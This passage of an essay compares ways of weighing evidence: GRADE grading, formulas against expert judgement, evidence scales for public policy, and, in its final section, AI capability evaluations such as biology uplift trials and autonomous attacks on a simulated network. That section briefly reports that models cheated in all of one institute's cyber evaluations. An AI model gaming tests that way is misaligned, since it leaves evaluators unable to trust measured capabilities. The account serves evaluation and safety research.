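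Only the moderate grade performed roughly as people expected. High-certainty estimates changed more often than expected, and many of the low and very low grades seemed too strict. Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. If we picked one of each at random and guessed that the one with the better grade was stable, tossing a coin when the grades were equal, we would be right between 56% and 58% of the time, depending on the definition of stability. The confidence intervals reach down to 50% or below, and we would expect to get 50% by tossing a coin for every pair.

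This is a poor result, though stability is an imperfect test. If ten cohort studies share the same confounding, an eleventh will probably produce a similar result, and the estimate will be stable but wrong. A GRADE rating of low certainty would be correct, but this test would count it as a mistake. Inconsistent grading also limits how well the grades can predict anything, and Gartlehner and colleagues report agreement between raters of only 0.56.

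### Twenty-five scales and one drug

Stegenga would rather score studies than sort them into levels. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni and colleagues (1999) showed how scoring can go wrong. They used each of 25 published quality scales to score 17 trials comparing two forms of the anti-clotting drug heparin in surgical patients, and to divide those trials into high and low quality.

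With six of the scales, the low-quality trials showed an advantage for the newer heparin and the high-quality trials did not. With seven others, the pattern was reversed. The remaining 12 scales made little difference. A reviewer who decided to trust only good trials could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on the choice of scale, even if every later step was mechanical.

The scales disagreed because their designers had chosen different items and weights. Some gave points for things like clear reporting, which may have little to do with bias. Jüni's team also looked at individual features of the trials and found that the apparent benefit of the newer heparin was about 35% larger when outcome assessors knew which drug a patient had received, although that estimate was very imprecise. They recommended examining such features one at a time rather than adding them up, and GRADE's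 separate domains are closer to this advice than a total score would be. This is a serious problem for Stegenga's preference for the scales, because he likes them for the freedom to set the weights.

### Automating GRADE

The GRADE Working Group is now trying to turn more of its method into rules. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, a tool that applies written decision rules to each domain while a person oversees the result. The developers are evaluating a first version, which the group has not yet formally approved, and plan to add generative AI features later.

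The tool should reduce disagreements like the one over what "very low" means. It may also make the grades somewhat better predictors, by removing noise. I doubt it will reduce the harder disagreements much, since someone still has to decide how small a benefit is worth having and whether the patients are similar enough. The tool is also hard to reconcile with CLARITY Research's advice that a rating should match the raters' overall impression. If the person overseeing GRADErater follows that advice and changes any rating that feels wrong, the ratings will lose much of their consistency.

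### Clinicians against formulas

The best evidence against unaided judgement comes from psychology. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of making predictions about a person, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. Either a clinician studies the case and forms an opinion, or someone puts the facts into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

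*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, covering medical diagnosis, mental health, job performance and other subjects. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. More experienced experts did not close the gap. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though an interview gives them extra information.

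One might suppose that the formulas won because statisticians had fitted them to large sets of past cases, which nobody has for most medical controversies. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that this is not the main reason. One of his examples was admission to a graduate programme in psychology. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the same students. Simply adding up a few standardised measures, such as test scores and previous grades, with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. (The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because Dawes had later ratings only for students it had admitted.)

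Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining them. Unlike a formula, people weigh the same fact differently from case to case. Even a formula that uses an expert's own typical weights tends to predict slightly better than that expert.

Dawes's results suggest that judgement is most valuable in choosing what to include, before anything is added up. Philosophers have described weighing evidence in almost the opposite way, with combining the findings as the step that most needs judgement.

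Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema nearly every Friday, and we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for the injury. The omicron variant was the same kind of exception for any rule based on the old antibody trials. But Meehl worried that clinicians see such exceptions too often. If experts could reliably tell real exceptions from imagined ones, they should have beaten the formulas more often than they did.

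### Experts with the same data

Experts who reach incompatible answers from the same information can't all be right, so disagreement limits how accurate they can be as a group. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data on football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for these players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Most of the methods were defensible, and neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

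Medicine has a closer test of experts against a rule. In 1992 Antman and colleagues compared the advice on heart attacks in textbooks and review articles with the pooled results of all the trials available when each was published. Experts took years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs after the pooled trials had shown that the drugs saved lives. Many also kept recommending routine lidocaine, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, although trials had never shown that it reduced deaths.

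But pooling trials can also mislead. In 1991 a meta-analysis of seven small trials with about 1,300 patients suggested that magnesium cut the odds of death after a heart attack by 55%. A few years later ISIS-4, a trial with 58,050 patients, found slightly more deaths with magnesium than without. Doctors who had thought the early result too good to be true were right. Core GRADE makes the same suspicion a rule by advising caution about very large effects in small trials.

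### Why a review of evidence is a harder case

Meehl, Grove and Dawes studied predictions that people make repeatedly. A parole board, for example, records the same facts about thousands of prisoners and learns within a few years who reoffended. Researchers can then work out which facts predict reoffending and count how often the board and the formula were right. By contrast, a panel that judged the evidence on masks in 2020 faced one question with an unusual mixture of evidence, and may never get a clear answer to check its verdict against.

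Dawes's equal weights don't need a large set of past cases, but they do need measures for which it is known whether a higher score predicts a better or worse outcome. That may be why adding up scores worked for student admissions and failed for the heparin trials. Good grades predict success in graduate school. Many items on a quality scale have no established link to wrong results, and including them in the total dilutes the items that do.

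The experts in these studies also usually worked alone and quickly. Guideline panels argue for days, and members may catch each other's oversights. This could make panels more accurate than the clinicians in Grove's studies, but nobody can be sure without measuring the panels' accuracy.

Researchers have tested both methods on one task close to judging evidence, which is predicting whether published experiments will replicate. Several large projects have repeated experiments in psychology and economics, and before the results were known, other scientists bet on which would succeed. Altmejd and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on simple features of the original papers, such as the size of the sample and of the effect. The models were right about 70% of the time, roughly as often as the betting markets. That is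 a respectable result for models given no knowledge of psychology, but they only matched the experts, and every case was of the same kind, a single experiment repeated.

### Who should do what

People grade a body of evidence more consistently with written rules than by unaided impression, and in Mustafa's experiment the difference was large. Nobody has shown that the rules also make grades more accurate, and Gartlehner's results suggest that the grades predict future findings much less well than readers assume. A panel should still use the rules, because readers can check a consistent grade and researchers can improve it, but it shouldn't treat a "high" grade as a guarantee that later studies will agree.

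Experts are probably better than rules at judging whether evidence is relevant. The insurance studies show that a good match between the questions can matter at least as much as the type of study, and only people who knew the drugs and the records could see where the questions didn't match. Experts' knowledge is most useful when they turn it into criteria that others can apply and test.

For combining findings, I would trust a simple formula over an expert's overall impression wherever similar cases come up often and somebody records the outcomes. For a one-off question with dissimilar evidence, the psychological studies give some reason to distrust confident impressions but no formula to use instead. Researchers could learn a good deal more about which method to trust by extending what RCT-DUPLICATE did with its two unfinished trials to fifty large trials. Before each trial's results were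 published, one panel could predict them from the earlier evidence by discussion, a second could use GRADE, and a third could use a fixed formula.

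## Do hierarchies built for medicine work for public policy?

Officials who choose between job schemes, policing methods and school reforms have adapted medicine's evidence rankings. The adapted rankings are fairly good at separating strong evaluations from weak ones, but they are much less help in predicting whether a scheme that worked in one place will work in another, which is the question officials usually face.

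### The Maryland scale

The best-known adaptation is the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale. David Farrington and colleagues set it out in a 2002 book on crime prevention, according to *Using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale to grade study quality* (2015). What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, uses a slightly stricter version, which it describes in *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*. The table applies that version to an invented question about whether grants help small firms grow.

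| Level | Kind of study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treated against untreated, or before against after, with no adjustment | Firms with grants grew faster than firms without |
| 2 | The same, with statistical adjustment | The same comparison, adjusted for size and industry |
| 3 | Change in a treated group against change in a similar untreated group | Growth before and after the grants in one region, against growth in a similar region without them |
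| 4 | Something close to chance decides who is treated | Firms that just passed the application threshold, against firms that just missed it |
| 5 | Random assignment | Officials award the grants by lottery |

The middle levels distinguish more finely between non-randomised studies than the Oxford levels do. That suits governments, which can rarely randomise a tax or a railway. *How to use our new scoring guide* explains that the centre's reviews use only studies at level 3 or above, though its toolkits also include level 2.

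A trial that starts with a score of 5 can lose points for problems in how it was carried out. Under the centre's *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale*, assessors check whether the randomisation succeeded, whether too many people dropped out, and whether the untreated group got some of the treatment anyway. One severe failure lowers the score to 4, and two or more lower it to 3. The centre concedes in *Distinguishing between good and bad impact evaluations* that ranking studies is "not an exact science".

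All these checks concern internal validity. Before scoring studies, the centre also screens them for relevance and geography, keeping those from Britain and other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This is a crude test of whether a result will hold elsewhere, because a study from Tennessee passes it whether the reader is in Tennessee, California or Leeds.

The British government announced a network of six What Works centres in 2013, but no single ranking of evidence governs British policy. The OECD's *Mobilising Evidence for Good Governance* lists separate standards from an early-intervention charity, a network of aid organisations, a youth research centre and several others.

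### A ranking inside an AI tool

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has built a hierarchy into Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence for policymakers. Aidan Kelly describes the design in Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*. At first the developers had a language model use a written rubric to give each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users could not tell how the model had reached them.

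The developers then split the job into steps. A model now reads a document's title and abstract and puts it in a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion. Each category has a fixed score, and simple rules adjust it, for example by lowering it for causal studies with small samples. When several documents concern the same kind of policy, the software starts from the highest qualifying score and caps it if the evidence is thin.

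The best model chose the right category for 69 of 90 documents (76.7%) that people had already labelled. With so small a sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 67% to 84%. It may be towards the lower end, because the developers tried several models and prompts on these documents and kept the best one. Some mistakes also matter more than others, because mistaking an opinion piece for a trial changes a document's score a great deal, while confusing a systematic review with a meta-analysis doesn't change it.

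A classifier that made no mistakes would still have the limits of the ranking it applies. You can rarely tell from an abstract that half the participants dropped out. Nesta also doesn't mention capping the score when studies contradict each other, so a policy with two trials with opposing results might still score highly for strength of evidence.

Kelly acknowledges that the developers compromised by giving randomised trials and quasi-experiments the same score to keep the ranking simple. The developers also wonder whether each policy area needs its own ranking. For example, someone planning social care for adults may learn more from interviews about how people experience a service than from a trial of its average effect. The software therefore still shows low-ranked documents, with the model's explanation for each classification, and lets users decide what to do with them.

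### Three claims that need different evidence

Kelly's example of social care points to a general problem. Officials use the word "works" for several different claims. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us". A good trial can establish that a policy works somewhere, but officials need to know whether it will work for them.

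Her argument starts from a simple equation for what happens to each person:

outcome = baseline + b × treatment + other causes

Here b is the treatment's effect on that person. It is seldom a fixed number, because the effect of most policies depends on other conditions, which Cartwright calls support factors. An ideal trial measures only the average of b among its participants. That average can shrink or reverse elsewhere, as with the invented drug that helped only carriers of a certain gene.

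Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers who took their children for health checks and kept them in school. It did well in a randomised trial, and some thirty countries introduced similar payments. Cartwright reports that Santiago Levy, who created Progresa, thinks such a scheme is bound to fail in many of the places that want one. Some of these places lack the clinics that mothers would have to attend.

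Some results do hold in new settings. In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011), Cartwright gives the example of the Heimlich manoeuvre, which clears a blocked airway in almost anyone because human bodies share the relevant structures. But doctors know from anatomy that it works so widely, and a handful of trials alone would not have shown this.

The usual advice is to look for trials in settings like one's own. The US Department of Education, for example, has told schools to seek successful trials in two or more typical school settings, including one similar to theirs. Cartwright objects that people run trials because they do not know all the factors that matter, so they can hardly tell which similarities to check. GRADE raters face the same difficulty when they assess indirectness.

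Stegenga adds a third claim, "it causes harm", which in medicine usually rests on evidence from low in the hierarchy. The same is probably true of policy. Cartwright discusses British social workers' worry about pressing fathers to attend parenting classes. The classes might help most families, but some fathers could feel publicly humiliated and become violent. A trial that measured children's average welfare could show a benefit even if a few children were seriously harmed, and caseworkers' reports might be the first sign of that harm.

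| Claim | Evidence to look for first | Evidence that helps less |
|---|---|---|
| It works somewhere | Randomised trials, then strong quasi-experiments | Interviews, expert opinion |
| It will work for us | Local facts about support factors, studies of how the policy works, a local pilot | More trials in places with different conditions |
| It causes harm | Case reports, routine records, studies of the policy at full scale | Small trials designed to detect benefits |

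The middle row is not really a ranking. In a hierarchy, a trial can replace a cohort study because both address the same question. But an official who has a trial from another country still needs a count of local clinics, and vice versa, because they address different questions.

### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

Starting in 1985, Tennessee randomly assigned about 11,600 young pupils in some 80 schools to small classes of 13 to 17 or ordinary classes of 22 to 25. Pupils in the small classes scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. This is level 5 evidence, and few education policies have evidence as good.

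In 1996 California began paying schools to reduce class sizes in the first four years from nearly 30 pupils to about 20. The LSE's *Evidence alone is not enough* gives the common verdict that smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee but failed in California. Naftali Weinberger (2014) explains in a review of Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's book *Evidence-Based Policy* that California was short of teachers and classrooms. Its schools hired more than 20,000 extra teachers within about three years, and the share of teachers without full credentials rose from around 2% to over 10%.

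It is too strong to say that California's class-size reductions failed, however. Nearly every district reduced class sizes at about the same time, so researchers had few large classes left for comparison. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin later estimated that smaller classes raised scores, other things being equal. In some schools, mainly those with mostly black pupils, weaker teaching cancelled part or all of the gain.

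Both findings can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that smaller classes raise scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and that having an unqualified new teacher lowers a pupil's score by 0.20. If the share of such teachers rises by 10 percentage points across the state, the average loss is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, which leaves most of the gain. In a school where the share rises by 50 points, the average loss is 0.10, which cancels the gain.

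To make this calculation in advance, California's officials needed a forecast of how many qualified teachers each district could hire, a count of spare classrooms, and an estimate of how much less pupils learn from a beginning teacher. Only the estimate comes from the kind of study that the Maryland scale ranks. The forecast and the count are administrative facts, and a reviewer who searched only for evaluations would not have found them.

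More trials like Tennessee's would not have helped much, because a small trial cannot detect harms that only a full-scale policy causes. An experiment in 80 schools barely affects the market for teachers, but a statewide policy can lead wealthier districts to suddenly advertise thousands of jobs, and experienced teachers may leave poorer districts to take them.

### Feeding children in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

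In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a nutrition programme with help from the World Bank. Local women weighed young children every month, advised mothers on feeding, and gave extra food to children who were severely malnourished or had stopped growing properly. There was no randomised trial of the programme, and in the World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994), the evaluators regretted that they had "no pure control areas". Many accounts misdescribe this evidence. *Making your policy work for you*, a report of a talk by Cartwright, wrongly states that a randomised trial proved the programme could work.

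The evaluators' data were still encouraging. Among participating children, the share who were badly underweight fell by 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points a year, depending on the area. A separate survey found a fall of 0.3 to 1.1 points a year in three districts outside the programme. The evaluators concluded that improvements were several times greater inside the programme, but those two sets of figures come from different sources. The separate survey also covered five programme districts, where the average fall was about 1.4 points a year, twice the 0.7 in the three other districts, though this comparison rests on very few districts. The evaluators credited nutrition programmes with between half and three-quarters of the decline. This evidence would probably rate a 2 or a weak 3 on the Maryland scale.

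In 1995 the World Bank approved a programme in Bangladesh modelled on this one. The new programme's target was to cut severe malnutrition among children under two by 40% and moderate malnutrition by 25%. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) brings together several studies of the results. In 2002 Save the Children found that 11% of children in project areas were severely malnourished, compared with 12% elsewhere, and 35% were moderately malnourished, compared with 36% elsewhere. The Bank's own evaluators, using matched comparison areas, put the final difference at 0.2 percentage points for severe malnutrition and 1.2 for moderate.

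Cartwright argues that the project taught the wrong people. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law decides who eats what. Families also replaced children's normal meals with the project's food instead of adding to them. So the principle that the two places shared was not "teach the mother and supply food" but perhaps "teach the person who controls the food, and make sure the child eats more". Teaching mothers and supplying food had done this in Tamil Nadu, but often did not in Bangladesh.

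The evaluators found that mothers-in-law mattered, but less than lack of money and time. In project areas, 94% of women knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53% managed to. The project was also badly run. About 70% of the children who qualified for extra food did not get it. The evaluators showed ten of the project's community workers a healthy child's growth chart, and none recognised it as healthy. Tamil Nadu had trained its workers for 60 days before they started and had fed children on site, where relatives were less likely to share the food.

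A level 5 trial in Tamil Nadu would not have provided the evidence that could have warned the Bank. That evidence was inexpensive to gather, and some of it already existed. Howard White, who wrote the 2005 assessment, learned about mothers-in-law from anthropological studies. The Bank's 1985 report on Bangladesh had called malnutrition essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment, which should have raised doubts about a project built around advice. A short test of the first workers would have shown that they were poorly trained. British aid officials wanted to understand malnutrition in the country better before anyone designed a large project, and the government of Bangladesh suggested a smaller pilot.

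### What the rankings protect against

The Bangladesh project is also one of the best arguments for evidence hierarchies. Severe malnutrition in the project areas fell by 61% between 1996 and 2003, far more than the target, and low birth weight fell by 38% in the later years. But low birth weight fell about as much in the comparison areas, and by the end severe malnutrition was hardly lower in the project areas than outside them. Anyone who relied on a before-and-after comparison, at level 1 of the scale, would have missed this and judged the project a great success.

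The people running the project rated its outcome "satisfactory" because their monitoring data, a weaker kind of evidence, showed large improvements. The independent evaluators changed the rating to "moderately unsatisfactory". By then the Bank had begun a national version and had promoted the original project with a video, computer projections of the benefits and trips for officials to see Tamil Nadu. A rule against expanding any programme without level 3 evidence would have stopped, or at least delayed, the national version, however persuasive its advocates were.

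Defenders of hierarchies can add that context is too easy to use as an excuse. Supporters of a failed programme can blame mothers-in-law, poverty, poor training or the season, and one of these will nearly always fit. Officials who dislike a successful programme can also say that their town is different. Cowen, Virk and colleagues found that British educators were much more sceptical of trial results than policymakers were. The educators may know how much classrooms vary, or they may dislike being told what to do, and we can't tell which from their scepticism alone.

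Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes trials of business policy, sensibly accepts that results may not transfer but argues that success elsewhere is an important starting point when there is no rigorous local evidence. Cartwright goes too far when she concludes that the Indian results were "not evidentially relevant" to Bangladesh. Extra food did help the most severely malnourished children there, as someone who knew only the Tamil Nadu results might have predicted.

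Claims about context are less vague when people have to test them. If mothers-in-law were the main obstacle, the project should have done better among women who lived apart from them. White did find that, in more conservative areas, women who lived with a mother-in-law were less likely to take part. But the data supported the explanation based on money and time more strongly than the popular one about mothers-in-law. Officials could follow Core GRADE's advice to reviewers and state in advance which families they expect an obstacle to affect.

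### Could Cartwright's remedy become a rule?

Cartwright wants officials to establish four things besides the policy's original success: that the same causal principle operates in both places, that the support factors are present, that the policy means the same thing locally (teaching mothers did not mean the same thing in Bangladesh), and that every step from policy to outcome holds. In their book, Cartwright and Hardie recommend two searches. In a horizontal search, an official lists the support factors and checks for each one. In a vertical search, the official looks for the description of the policy that fits both places.

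The horizontal search is easier to turn into a rule. A state could refuse to fund smaller classes in any district that cannot show it has the rooms and qualified applicants. Two competent teams with the same staffing figures would nearly always agree on which districts qualify. But Weinberger points out that the search is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. If a district has some qualified applicants but fewer per pupil than Tennessee had, the list does not show how much smaller the benefit will be.

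The vertical search is much harder to write down. Weinberger asks why the lesson of Tamil Nadu should be "teach the person with power over the food" rather than "teach the person who looks after the child". Both descriptions fit the Indian results but lead to different projects in Bangladesh, and Cartwright and Hardie give little guidance on how to choose between them. Weinberger suggests measuring how much of a policy's effect passes through each intermediate step while the policy is still in its first location. If children in Tamil Nadu had gained weight mainly because mothers changed what the family bought, evaluators would have had a reason to ask who does the shopping in Bangladesh.

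White's *Theory-based impact evaluation* sets out six principles that come close to a procedure: map the causal chain, understand the context, expect effects to differ between groups, measure impact against a credible comparison, check the facts about each step, and mix methods. Like GRADE's headings, these make people address questions they might otherwise skip. They would have helped in Bangladesh, where the Bank's main planning document referred to mothers 35 times and to husbands and mothers-in-law once each. But two teams could follow all six principles and still draw different causal chains, and a team that doesn't know about the mother-in-law's role may leave it out.

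A local trial can catch some of what the team overlooks. Apolitical's *The replication puzzle* recounts how the Nurse-Family Partnership, in which nurses visit young first-time mothers, did well in American trials. England was already running the programme at 132 sites when researchers tested it there and found no effect. If the trial had come first, nobody would have needed to guess which American support factor was missing. The UK government's *Key considerations around setting up a What Works Centre* recommends further trials for this purpose, but only in its best-funded model, at £10 million.

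Officials could reasonably require both a written list of support factors and a local pilot with a comparison group for any expensive policy imported from elsewhere. Neither is enough alone. In California, a few districts running a pilot would probably have hired all the teachers they needed, and only the state's staffing figures could have shown that there would be too few for the full policy.

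## How is conflicting evidence about AI capabilities weighed now?

People who decide whether an AI model is safe to release have much the same problem as officials who import a policy. A model may do something in a test but not elsewhere, or fail a test but succeed for someone who uses it better. AI companies and government testers have several kinds of evidence, which often conflict. They have written procedures for turning results into verdicts, but no procedure in general use fixes how much weight a benchmark score should get relative to a trial with people. Some researchers have proposed hierarchies of AI evidence like those in medicine, but for now experts use their judgement to weigh one kind against another.

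### Five kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) covers four of the five main kinds of evidence.

A computer can mark the questions or short tasks in a benchmark, which makes it practical to cover many subjects, but AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitBench, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

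In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to help with something harmful. They notice things a fixed test would miss, but they usually try each scenario only once. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, add that these exercises tend to stop as soon as the model produces something harmful. Testers rarely check whether anybody could use it, or could have found the same information with a search engine.

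For agent tasks, testers give a model tools and a goal in a simulated setting and let it work through many steps alone. One such setting is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into.

An uplift trial compares people with and without AI help on the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio. If 10% of people succeed with ordinary tools and 30% succeed when they also have AI, the uplift is 3. They also want a third group in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people contribute anything. Such trials can take months to plan and run, and companies release new models in the meantime.

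The fifth kind of evidence is incidents in use, such as attacks in which criminals used AI. These incidents are the most direct evidence of real-world harm, but they come late and depend on somebody noticing and reporting them.

All of these depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a system's best performance. A poor score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changes both measured capability and how fast the best models seem to improve. A good score can also mislead, since AISI reported in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

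### Biology: good answers, unsuccessful novices

In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues gave virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory work in their own specialities. The virologists averaged 22%, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 44%. In May 2025, Anthropic described a small uplift trial in the system card, or safety report, for its Claude 4 models. Participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

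Both of these tests were on paper. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help makes a difference in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

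Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

This is less reassuring than "no significant difference" may sound. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the interval allows a rate of up to 17% with AI. Other measures tended to favour the AI group. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group, and 69% of that group grew cells successfully, against 55% of the internet group. A statistical model that pooled the tasks gave an uplift of 1.4 on a typical task (range 0.7 to 2.6), but the researchers added that analysis afterwards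 because so few people had finished.

How reassuring the trial is depends on how large an uplift would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect. The trial is reassuring about these models by that standard, because a fivefold uplift is far outside the interval. But it can't reassure someone who thinks doubling the number of capable amateurs would be dangerous. GRADE panels face a similar choice when they set the smallest benefit worth having.

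Hong and colleagues give two possible reasons why the models did so much better on benchmarks. The first is that benchmarks leave out what makes laboratory work hard. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. The second is that novices did not get the best out of the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

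People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which is weak evidence against the second explanation. It would be even weaker if the heaviest users were the people struggling most. Which explanation is right matters because novices will probably get better at using AI, and better models may need less skilful prompting, but neither change would help someone with contaminated cells as much.

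In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which covers weapons that are not novel. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

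Using the trial as evidence that Anthropic was too cautious about Opus 5.5 would be a mistake. The newest Claude model in the trial, Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended, and over a year of development separates it from Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The trial has even less bearing on the higher threshold, because it tested whether novices could carry out known procedures. A model that is little help with that might still help a specialist design something new.

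A company can also reasonably add safeguards on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to claim an effect, because missing a dangerous model would be far worse than restricting a harmless one. But this argument depends on weighing the consequences of each mistake, and the company that weighs them also sells the model.

### Cybersecurity: one network, twelve break-ins

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest cyber range so far. AISI had deliberately not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs,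 at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI reported in April that the best model at the time had completed an earlier, weakly defended range in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were below 78%, such a streak would happen less than one time in twenty. It is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs attacked the same one. Similarly, The Decoder reports that AISI treated a comparison of models on its earlier ranges as weaker evidence than a comparison on short hacking tasks, because there were fewer scenarios.

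In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) goes through the caveats in AISI's technical report. Some suggest the result overstates the danger, and others suggest it understates it.

| Feature of the test | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI responded to signs of an attack | Easier than attacking an organisation with a security team |
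| The models' safeguards were off | Little effect on what the models can do, but ordinary users would get less help |
| A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | Easier, because it removed a stage |
| One of the operating system's built-in protections was off | Probably easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear |
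| The models worked without human guidance | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with them |

The most serious limitation is probably that the test had no defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a security team a good deal of time to notice the attacker and shut it out. The test did not measure how often a team would notice. But many organisations have nobody watching their networks overnight, and for them the test may be fairly realistic in this respect.

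AISI was right to turn the safeguards off, because it wanted to know what the models could do. Its tests don't measure what members of the public could do with them. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. We can't convert these figures into a success rate for attacks, because an attacker can reword a refused request, but a 15-hour attack needs the model to cooperate many times.

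Testing a model without safeguards also gives a rough forecast of what attackers could do later. People can download open-weight models and often remove their safeguards. The Decoder reports that on AISI's ranges these models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, attackers could have something like GPT-6 Astra, without safeguards, by spring 2027. AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in capability.

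Because of the setup error, nobody can tell from these runs whether the models would have got through the outer defences. But the models still had to take over well-protected internal machines by a route that nobody had prepared for them, and the error doesn't explain that. AISI could find out how much the error mattered by fixing it and repeating the test, which would be cheap at $168 a run.

Other evidence was less dramatic. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 30% to 63% at the three lower difficulty levels, but the model solved none of the "elite" challenges. Evidence from incidents was mixed. During the summer of 2026, models from four companies had reached real-world systems during security evaluations, and software makers were issuing fixes at record rates. Yet Martin (2026) reported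 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The incidents conflict with the range result less than they seem to. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Few attackers can have had GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, so we would not expect to see its full abilities in attacks yet. The results on Irregular's elite challenges are harder to reconcile with those on Zero Energy, because GPT-6 Astra took both tests. The elite challenges may be harder, Irregular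 may have allowed less compute, or the setup error may have mattered more than it appears. Someone would have to compare the two tests in detail to find out.

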